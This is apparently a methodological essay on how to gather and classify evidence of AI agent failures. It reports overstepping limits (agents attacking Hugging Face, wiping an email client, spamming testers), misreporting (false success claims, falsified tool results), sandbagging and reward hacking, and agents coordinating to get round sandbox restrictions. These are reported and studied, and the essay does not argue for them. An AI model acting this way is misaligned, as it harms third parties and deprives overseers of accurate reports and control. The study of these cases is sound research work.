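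Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that they noticed the failure modes by reading and did not count them. They also acknowledge that they kept no controlled record of the changes they made to the system along the way, such as planning several hypotheses per idea instead of one. The fourth project may have succeeded because of its topic, a better system or luck. Their summary lists drift as a main problem in all three failed projects, which makes it a good candidate for a proper test. It lists a bias toward training defaults in two of the failures and also in the success, so that bias evidently doesn't always make a project fail by itself.

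The self-tasking agent that Nachkov and colleagues described in October 2025 also tended to choose familiar tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. These are common exercises in the text that models learn from, which plausibly explains what both teams observed, though neither tested this explanation.

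The agent's behaviour changed easily with its prompts. It explored its environment only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to store each task with the action and the outcome. It adjusted its choices when a user asked for novelty, but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off. A researcher who had tried only one prompt might have reported that the model lacked curiosity or that it was obsessive, depending on the prompt. Nachkov and colleagues give no counts, so readers cannot tell how large any of these effects was.

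### Saul's 24 hours in business

In July 2026 the American company Bottleneck Labs gave an agent called Saul, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a small business to grow. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale that serves as a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. According to the company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Saul also had $350, full control of a Mac mini, an email address and unlimited tokens. After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, Saul had $250.50 left and had earned nothing, and the number of users had risen from 61 to 66.

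The company's headline gives the loss as $447, but the balance fell by only $99.50, the exact price of a campaign Saul set up on TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise*, a French news article, notes that the company never explains the $447 figure. The article also reproduces posts Alex Reibman made during the experiment, which differ from the company's later account. Reibman mentions 100 testers and gives the instruction as "Make as much money as possible", while the company's account mentions 50 testers and an instruction to grow the business.

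The exact instruction matters a good deal. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a much longer version, in which Saul was told that this was the company's final test, that the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly, and that any money left at the end would count for nothing.

Bottleneck Labs describes an agent that became desperate near the deadline and started to cheat. Saul configured the TestFi campaign to give testers an incentive to buy the app, changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also sent the app's testers so many emails that one of them complained. Most of this looks less like panic under the longer prompt. If user numbers decide whether the company survives and leftover cash is worthless, spending $99.50 on users is close to following instructions. The emails are harder to excuse, since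 being under pressure to grow didn't give Saul permission to spam people.

Faulty tools also narrowed Saul's options. Saul could not post on Reddit because of bot detection and its own trouble with browsers, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and the company admits it had not tested that system adequately. Google Chrome then used up all the computer's memory and froze the run for three hours, an eighth of its total length. Saul never detected the memory problem, and the company reasonably counts this failure as a gap in ability.

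Some of what Saul did does not fit the story of a ruthless agent. Before promoting the app in a forum for patients, it asked the forum's founder for permission. When a bot check stopped it from posting, it asked the founder to post for it, and he agreed. We cannot tell from a single run whether Saul would have bought users if the advertising accounts had worked, or if the prompt had left out the threat of closure.

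### Emergence World and the 683 crimes

Emergence World looks more like a controlled comparison. In 2026 the company Emergence AI set up five copies of a simulated town whose agents had identical roles and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had to earn "energy" to survive and could vote on how to govern the town. They also had tools for acts that the rules forbade, such as arson.

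The most widely repeated result is that Gemini committed 683 crimes in 15 days, but press accounts conflict about whether "Gemini" means one agent or ten. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* first attributes the 683 crimes to ten Gemini agents together, and a paragraph later to "just one". The company's own *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives 683 as the total for the Gemini town, or about 68 per agent. Fortune (2026) also reports it as the town's total, and alphai.cz (2026), a blog that reproduces the company's chart, describes curves for whole worlds rather than individuals.

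According to the blog's reading of the chart, the mixed town had 352 crimes, Grok 183, GPT-5-mini two and Claude none. These totals cover different lengths of time. The Grok town collapsed after about four days, so it averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. The Gemini town had about the same daily average, but its total is nearly four times as high because it lasted nearly four times as long. The GPT-5-mini town ran for only seven days.

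Even with runs of equal length, one run per town could not separate the model's effect from chance. Each count reflects both the model's steady tendency and chance variation in that run, so differences between towns are partly due to chance, and one town would come first even if all the models were alike.

Having ten agents and 15 days of data helps less than it seems to, because the agents react to each other and each day starts with the damage left from the day before. Live Science reports that two agents, Flora and Mira, declared themselves partners, became disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. If they had never met, the town's later history might have been different. In the Grok town, crime was low for two days and then rose sharply on the third. In a process like this, a small early accident can lead to a very large total, so counts may vary widely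 between repeated runs.

Emergence AI did run each configuration several times. It says the published figures come from "one representative run", and that the numbers varied between runs but each town's broad behaviour stayed the same. If so, the gap between Claude's zero and Gemini's 683 is unlikely to be luck alone. But readers cannot tell how large the gap usually is without the number of runs and the range of their counts, and calling the run "representative" does not explain how the company chose it.

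The counts are also hard to interpret. Fortune calls the Claude town the most socially stable and reports that its agents approved 98% of what they voted on. That approval rate could reflect good order, or the same readiness to agree that spread o3's contact list through the AI Village. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, in an interview with Live Science, warned against overinterpreting single runs and argued that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain what happens in them.

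### The objection to anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues make the most thorough case against this kind of evidence. They criticize research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, but their objections to anecdotes, missing controls and mentalistic language also apply to most of the reports above.

Anecdotes tend to lose their circumstances as people repeat them. In a famous example from 2023, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had also operated the website, because the model could not browse. Selective reporting adds to the problem. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers celebrated, but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless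 combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Saul's heavily loaded instructions may have prompted Saul's behaviour in a similar way.

A control condition would show what the agent does when the suspected cause is absent. For Saul, the control might keep the same business and broken tools but use a neutral prompt. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the cover story. A model that wavers between two contradictory instructions seems sinister if one of them is to shut itself down, but would seem trivial if it were choosing between two desserts.

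They object to words like "panicked" because they explain behaviour as well as describe it. Anyone can check that "Saul changed the price six times in 12 hours", but "Saul panicked" is a theory about why. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve "deception" for a system that misleads someone despite having an accurate representation of the truth. By that standard, o3's contact list was probably not deception if o3 had lost track of having invented it. The 64 cases from the Village are closer to deception because the agent's reasoning mentioned the plan to fabricate, though written reasoning does not always show what caused an action.

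### What one case can establish

People usually defend case reports as existence proofs, and Tekofsky describes the Village in those terms. One observed case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The 93-person list refuted the claim that a group of agents from different companies will always catch each other's fabrications, and no number of further runs in which the agents did catch an error would restore it.

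An existence proof still needs a sound log to establish that the agent did what is claimed. The TaskRabbit story is poor proof that a model will think of hiring a human, since a human thought of it. Saul's emails are a better existence proof, because the agent chose to send them, using its own account, and nothing in the published instructions asked for bulk email. An existence proof also covers only the model and set-up that produced it, so the Village's evidence about o3 has little bearing on the models of late 2026, except as a reason to check them.

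Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but argue that they are not enough to judge the risk. They give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's ball out when it was in. This could be a mistake or the start of a pattern of cheating, and an observer would need to see more calls to know which. This is a fair point about claims concerning a model's character, but an operator who wants to prevent harm can often act on less evidence. After the unsolicited emails, the Village team told its agents not to write to strangers. This was sensible whether such emails came once a year or once a day, because the instruction had little downside and the recipients had never agreed to take part.

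Case reports are also a good source of hypotheses. The invented partnerships prompted the Village's search of 109,000 summaries, and Trehan and Chopra plan controlled experiments on the failure modes they noticed. Researchers then need repeated runs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and reruns with one thing changed to find its cause.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that an anecdote always come with a count and a description of the circumstances. For the newsletter agent, this means saying that one of three reports was false, noting that all three came from one agent in one run, and attaching the full prompt. The three reports are not independent trials, because the agent kept the same notes file from week to week. If the false figure of 140 was saved in that file, a fourth report that repeated it would add almost no evidence about the model.

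## Failures provoked by red teams and failures found in use

A description of a failure should also state whether anyone was trying to cause it. Suppose a friend of the newsletter's owner emails the agent, poses as the owner and asks for the subscriber list, and the agent sends it. The friend has acted as a red team, which attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and has shown that an impostor can get the list. If the agent attaches the list to a routine email without anyone asking, that is an incident. Checking who is asking would help with the first problem but not the second.

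Calculating a failure rate from either event requires knowing how many chances the agent had to fail. The friend may have succeeded on the first try or the thirtieth, and the agent may have sent five routine emails that month or 500.

### Six agents and twenty people trying to break them

*Agents of Chaos* reports mostly provoked failures. In February 2026 the research team set up six agents on OpenClaw, the scaffold involved in Summer Yue's inbox accident. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine that ran day and night, memory files, an email account, a place in a Discord group chat and unrestricted command-line access. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers probed them for two weeks and were encouraged to break whatever they could.

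OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channel. The team did not follow this advice, so the results apply to agents that strangers can talk to.

The study's timeline contains 16 case studies: eight harmful, four labelled "community" and four defensive, in which the agents resisted. Agents also passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to one another.

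In the first harmful case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered a "nuclear" option, a reset of its email set-up, which she approved twice. Ash then wiped the local email program, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

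The two failures in this case had different origins. The researcher provoked the wipe, and the missing tool contributed to it. But nobody had asked Ash to claim a success it had not checked, and that false report resembles those agents produce in ordinary use. It therefore makes sense to label the origin of each behaviour separately rather than give the whole run one label.

Another case began with a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The team then tried to cause a loop deliberately, in four ways:

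- Asked to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- Asked to monitor a file that each check would alter, it started two background scripts with no end point and reported that the set-up was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, the agent Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, and took about six minutes to sort this out.
- Told to keep answering each other, Ash and Flux talked for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves.

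Across all four attempts, the agents' trouble with stopping looks limited to carelessness about background jobs. Both conversations ended without human help, but Flux left a background job running indefinitely in the fourth attempt too. A write-up of the second attempt alone would suggest that these agents can't tell when to stop.

### What the successful defences add

The researchers planted a Social Security number and bank details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number directly, but handed over the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. The refusal rules out the simplest explanation for the leak, that Jarvis couldn't recognise the number as sensitive. Jarvis did not apply the same caution to a larger request that included the number. Without the refusal, the owner might have tried to improve Jarvis's recognition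 of sensitive data, which wasn't the problem.

The agents Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for a stranger but would not let that person browse their configuration files. After a non-owner invented a deadline, Ash gave that person a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine. Doug and Mira ran on Claude and Ash on Kimi, so the difference might come from the model rather than from agents protecting their own settings better than other people's mail.

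Defences also need to be examined as closely as failures. When a stranger asked for a meeting with Doug's owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so. If researchers recorded only whether the attack succeeded, they would count this as a success for the agent.

The ratio of eight harmful cases to four defensive ones is not an attack success rate, because the team picked the cases to illustrate different mechanisms and participants were free to change their approach until something worked. The team wanted to show that such cases can occur and did not try to estimate how often they do. A small project that also wants a rate can ask its testers to write down each attempt before they see the result, including the uninteresting ones. A figure such as "three of 11 requests from four testers" is rough but usable, though it applies only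 to those testers' skill and persistence.

The study provides much weaker evidence about what agents do when left alone. OpenClaw wakes an agent every half hour to look for work and can run scheduled jobs, but the agents seldom used these features on their own, and people started most of their actions. Scheduled jobs also failed often until a software upgrade on February 10. The agents therefore had far fewer opportunities to misbehave unprompted than one would expect from two weeks of running time.

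Researchers can also tempt an agent without asking it to misbehave. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents in two games tools for colluding secretly, and described the tools as unfair and harmful to the other players. Agents built on 12 models were willing to collude when it gave them an advantage. Because the experimenters control the offer, they can count how often agents decline it. But one of the games is about bluffing, so an agent might treat a cheating tool as part of the rules.

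### Keeping natural and prompted runs apart

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset in which the origin of each behaviour is explicit (METR, 2025). It assembled the dataset from 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks, looking mainly for reward hacking (exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

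| Type of run in MALT | Number | Where the runs came from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, with a behaviour of interest | 171 | Searches of existing runs for odd scores and suspicious words, then human review |
| Prompted | 1,505 | Instructions to the model to misbehave |
| Benign | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No behaviour detected or induced, no full review |

The natural runs include 103 cases of reward hacking and 32 in which the model gave up with plenty of resources left. METR also searched for natural sandbagging but found none, so it told models to sandbag and to avoid getting caught. All the sandbagging runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because it followed these instructions far more reliably than the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR tried. The large number of sandbagging examples therefore reflects one model's obedience and doesn't show how often models sandbag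 unasked.

A transcript alone may not show that the behaviour was prompted. The prompted models kept mentioning in their reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task, which would have made the examples too easy to detect. METR had another model edit those mentions out, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. This suits METR's purpose of testing software that detects misbehaviour, but anyone who found the edited text without its label would take it for strong evidence of a malicious disposition.

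METR also warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate. Dividing the 171 natural cases by the 9,414 runs without an instruction to misbehave gives 1.8%. But METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign runs to be mislabelled, which would add nearly 500 cases and raise the figure to about 7%. Even that figure would depend on the tasks METR chose and the runs its searches found. A researcher who searches a week of logs for the word "cheat" has the same problem on a smaller scale.

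### A catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) leaves out tests designed to bring out misbehaviour. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred in real use. The 18 from its own tests were unprovoked but did not happen in use, so a record of a failure's origin needs to state separately whether it was provoked and whether it happened in use.

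METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets round routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model ranks the incidents within each tier.

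Researchers running small experiments can borrow both scales, because the same behaviour often scores differently on each. Saul's bulk emails were overreach with no apparent attempt at concealment. The newsletter agent's false count would score on deception only if the agent knew the true figure, and it would score zero on overreach. The word "knowingly" makes the scales hard to apply without access to the agent's reasoning. When it is unclear from the log what the agent knew, leaving a score blank is better than guessing.

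Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs.

These numbers cover only the incidents that reached METR. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, supplied 21 incidents, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. A company that publishes more detail has more incidents in the catalogue, so these counts are not a reliable measure of how often each company's models misbehave. METR had also found over 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones that seemed most interesting, so that part of the catalogue looks more dramatic than a typical sample would. However, companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

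Incident databases can also get basic facts wrong. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, places the events in spring 2024, but they took place in 2026. Anyone who used the entry to study how agents have changed over time would date this behaviour two years too early.

### What outsiders learned from 18,000 posts

In this case, agents left about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on DSEWiki, a nearly disused German wiki about programming. According to the news article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts and pieced them together. TechSpot dates the discovery to late August 2026, and the story was in the press by early September. The four researchers published their analysis and the data at collusion.wiki.

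Public records show that the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and that 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits came from internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The posts also show that agents had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five, with plenty of time for the first and as little as 65 seconds for some later ones. Many agents had the same questions, so one agent could need answers that another had already found. They shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions.

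In Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on May 24, and activity jumped on June 16, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. When a human moderator started deleting pages, agents responded by making backup copies. The posts stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened, because visits from its offices began the day before the posts stopped.

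The evidence about motive is weaker. Agents asked each other for upcoming questions, which would have given them more time to find the answers, so wanting to do well on the task is a plausible motive. But the reasons an agent posts for its peers may differ from those in its private reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this private reasoning, which only OpenAI has, would be much better evidence. They also could not establish whether the task was part of training or a test.

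The posts also cannot provide a rate. They contain over 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but an agent that did its task without writing on the wiki left no post to count.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode for METR and the research group Redwood Research. They had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning.

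The attack rate calculated from these records depends on which agents are counted. At most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack. The share was about 58% among those that used the message board, and over 90% among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. The first figure applies to a new agent started on the same test, and the last to an agent already in contact with a group planning an attack. As in the AI Village, the agents influenced one another, so for estimating how often such attacks happen, this is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

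Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the test pushed them towards cheating. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, which they had not intended. This kind of accidental provocation is also easy to miss in a small experiment, for example when an agent is told to advertise a product but every advertising account is locked.

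The fuller record made the most difference to the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder, relaying OpenAI's early account, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the automatic scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Stealing solutions was apparently one motive, but probably not the main one.

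The agents were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly believed that it would also read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They had concluded this from the paper that describes ExploitGym. The belief explains why hundreds of them attacked another company more than two days after they had worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. Some of their messages refer to this check, so someone who read only the messages might have guessed at the motive. Only OpenAI could reveal that its version of the test had no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

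The agents' reasoning also changes how the attempts at concealment should be read. Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, although the altered records alone would suggest that the agents were hiding from their human overseers. Signs of an intent to deceive people were rare, though a few agents attached innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes. The falsified results were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

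Ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so. The agents that traded ways round a restriction on the wiki presumably knew about the restriction, but their posts don't show whether any of them hesitated.

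Some questions about motive remained open even with the transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, so they could not test whether agents would behave differently on a solvable task. An OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many joined in, but how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text.

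Full reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

### What the fuller record cost

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 in free credits to have AI agents analyse the data. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens and those from a small experiment would usually be much shorter. The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation, so the investigators could not rule out that the analysis was deceptive.

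The investigators' conclusions changed as they got more data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified some tool results until the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

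A researcher with 20 runs can avoid the selection problem by keeping every transcript and setting a rule in advance for which ones to read. Deciding which runs matter is harder with many agents. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

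## Sorting failures by hand into reproducible categories

Forty logged failures are hard to learn from until someone has sorted them into categories. The researcher may simply sort them into the categories they expected, since anyone who starts with one called "deception" is likely to find runs to put in it. A classification is reproducible if a second person, given the same runs and written definitions, puts most of the failures in the same categories. Both people could still make the same mistake, but other researchers can't make much use of a count that only the person who made it can reproduce.

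Much recent work on agents uses a procedure from the social sciences. Researchers describe each failure freely, group the descriptions and write definitions. Two people then label the same runs independently, and the team revises the definitions that caused disagreement. Finally, someone tests the definitions on runs that were not used to write them.

### Describing failures before naming them

A good first description of the newsletter agent's failure is "Friday's report gives 140 subscribers, but the mailing service lists nine." Writing "the agent lied about its results" already assigns the failure to a category and guesses at a motive.

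For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, experts began by reading complete runs, including the code, data files and final reports, and writing down whatever failures they saw, without a checklist. The three annotators for *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agent failures, also began with free notes. They merged related notes as they went and stopped when new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. A small project can use the same rule. If the last ten runs added three new kinds, it is too early to finalize the categories.

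Reading only the failed runs would miss errors that an agent later corrected. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) tested phone-operating agents under disruptions, and two of its authors went through every run step by step, including the successful ones. They wrote free-form notes on runs from 150 tasks, then used the other 450 tasks to merge and refine the categories, and ended with ten categories.

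Shi and colleagues, who ran agents on 54 benchmarks, saved reading time by having a Claude model write the descriptions. The model read a sample of failed runs from every benchmark and wrote one sentence on the root cause of each failure, for example that the agent had deleted a test instead of fixing the bug. The team then clustered the sentences and merged near-duplicates into candidate categories. But a sentence about a root cause is already an interpretation, and someone who groups only the sentences cannot notice what the model missed.

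### Writing definitions that exclude things

A usable definition has a one-sentence statement, a clear example, a borderline example and a list of exclusions. The exclusions are probably the most useful part, because each one shows the rater which neighbouring category to use instead.

Shi and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an agent can wrongly declare a task finished. A run is an "Unverified Claim" if the agent skipped a check it could have run, a "False Success Claim" if the agent wrote its own check and it passed, and a "Hidden-Test Regression" if the agent passed the tests that came with the task but failed the hidden ones. Without these distinctions, a rater could defend putting many runs in any of the three categories.

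If the newsletter agent queried the mailing service for the count, received 9 and reported 140, its failure fits none of these categories. The agent ran a check, and the definition of "False Success Claim" explicitly excludes agents whose own check came back negative, so a researcher using this scheme would have to choose "other".

Every scheme needs an "other" option and a "cannot tell" option. Raters use "other" when the failure is clear but no category fits, and many such cases suggest that a category is missing. They use "cannot tell" when the log doesn't contain enough information to decide, which usually means that the recording needs to improve. If raters have to choose a named category every time, the counts hide both problems.

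The number of categories should suit the number of failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used 88 categories, fixed before labelling began, including some for failures that were expected but had not yet been seen. Ten of the 88 never occurred. Empty categories are informative in a large study, but with only 40 failures, most of the 88 would be empty and almost none would have enough cases to compare. Five to ten categories is a more realistic start for a small project.

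### Symptom, cause, step and severity

A label like "memory failure" combines what went wrong with why. If the explanation later turns out to be mistaken, the researcher has to reclassify the run, which also changes the count of what agents did. With separate labels for the behaviour and its explanation, the researcher can correct the explanation without changing the count.

They also keep faults in the environment from counting against the agent. On one audio benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that agents had to judge things like a speaker's emotion from a text transcript because the software had thrown away the sound. The symptom was a wrong answer caused by a broken task. On several document-reading tasks, all 16 combinations of model and scaffold reached the same answer, but the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was incorrect.

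Suppose the saved prompts show that the newsletter agent's note lost the word "target" at step 398, and that at step 413 the model received both the altered note and the fresh count of nine. The labels for the false report might then look like this.

| Label | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | False report: the stated figure contradicts an outside check | The report gives 140; the nightly download lists nine |
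| Cause | Memory error; cannot tell why the model preferred the note to the fresh count | Notes before and after step 398; prompt for step 413 |
| Step where it began | 398 | Notes file |
| Step where it first showed | 413 | Text of the report |
| Severity | 2 of 4 | The report misled only the owner, who corrected it the same day |

On the severity scale used here, 1 means no effect outside the run, 2 means a reversible loss to the owner, 3 means an effect on outsiders, and 4 means lasting harm. The record should also keep the previous stage's label for whether anyone provoked the failure.

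*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer across several applications. It uses separate labels for the root-cause step, the first step where the failure becomes visible, and the type of error. Its ten annotators had to cite the steps that supported each label. This takes longer, but it makes disagreements much easier to settle, because two raters can see whether they interpreted the same steps differently or relied on different ones.

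"The step where it began" also needs a definition. *AgentRx* looks for the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent never recovers, which for the newsletter is arguably step 398. *Locating Hidden Failures* counts a step as an error only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any solution. By that standard, if the scaffold had cut the text at step 398, the error would instead be at step 413, where the model had the nine in front of it. This standard also guards against hindsight, because an agent that trusts a plausible tool reply has not made an error just because the reply later proves false.

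Raters usually find some of these labels easier than others. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* (2026), a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, and equally often for the harm. One student matched 86% on each of these but only 72% on the failure mode. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, experts found it easier to agree that a code file contradicted a report than to judge the agent's thinking. Therefore, the symptom is likely to be the most reliable label for the newsletter agent and the cause the least reliable, so a table of results should probably count symptoms first.

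### Two raters and kappa

The second rater should practise on a few runs that will not count, then label the real ones without seeing anyone else's answers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) took both precautions. Its second annotator labelled 150 failures from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and 80 cases from published papers, along with 50 steps that were not failures, to test whether a rater finds failures where there are none. The paper also reports agreement between two people separately from agreement between a person and a language model, which is sensible because the two can differ a lot.

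The percentage of runs on which two people agree is easy to misread. Suppose they label 100 runs, agree on 90, and each mark 10 runs as containing a false report. If each had chosen their 10 at random, both would mark a given run with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

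kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low here because 85 of the 90 agreements were on runs that neither person marked. Of the 15 runs that at least one person thought contained a false report, both marked only five. A second rater who marked nothing would also agree with the first on 90 runs, but the kappa would be 0.

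Kappa depends on how common the category is. If each rater had marked 50 runs and the two had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa is also imprecise when few runs carry the label. In the original example, if the raters had marked six runs in common instead of five, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56. A small team should therefore publish the four counts (both, neither, and each rater alone) beside kappa.

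A kappa value applies only to the label it was calculated for. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports values of 0.77 to 0.88 on the 30% of three agents' runs that a second person labelled. These values measure agreement on whether the agent completed the task, not on the root-cause step or the type of error. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, reports values of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. Two people checked and finalised draft annotations written by a language model, so some of that agreement may come from reading the same drafts.

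### Revising the definitions and settling disagreements

An average over all categories can hide one that people don't apply consistently. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures in multi-agent systems. They agreed well on the type of step that had failed (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.811). Kappa was only 0.374 for one category, which depended on whether an agent was repeating itself or had stalled. The final review added 123 category labels, and 86 of them were for this category. The study then added an explicit rule for the category's boundary.

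Shi and colleagues had two panels of three people judge 182 failed runs, answering "match" or "no match" for each of 18 candidate categories and citing evidence. (Their main text instead gives two annotators, 200 runs and 12 categories.) The pooled kappa was 0.66. Six categories fell below 0.5, so the team folded them into "Others" in their main results. "Calculation Mismatch" failed because one panel used it as a catch-all for wrong numbers, and three other categories failed because one panel never used them.

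Removing a category makes the remaining figures more reliable, but the failures it described still happened. "Premature Termination", in which an agent announces its next action and then stops, was one of the six removed categories. A small team that cares about such a failure would do better to rewrite the definition and try again than to drop the category.

When raters disagree, they can discuss the case, or a third person can decide which label to keep, as in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. Shi and colleagues instead took the union of the two panels' answers, applying a category if any annotator had marked it. They reasoned that one person who can quote concrete evidence is enough. The union rule catches failures that a tired rater missed, but it also keeps every false alarm and can change the headline rate a great deal. In the example of 100 runs, the rate of false reports is 15% under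 the union rule and 5% if both raters must agree. Papers should state which rule they used to calculate a published rate.

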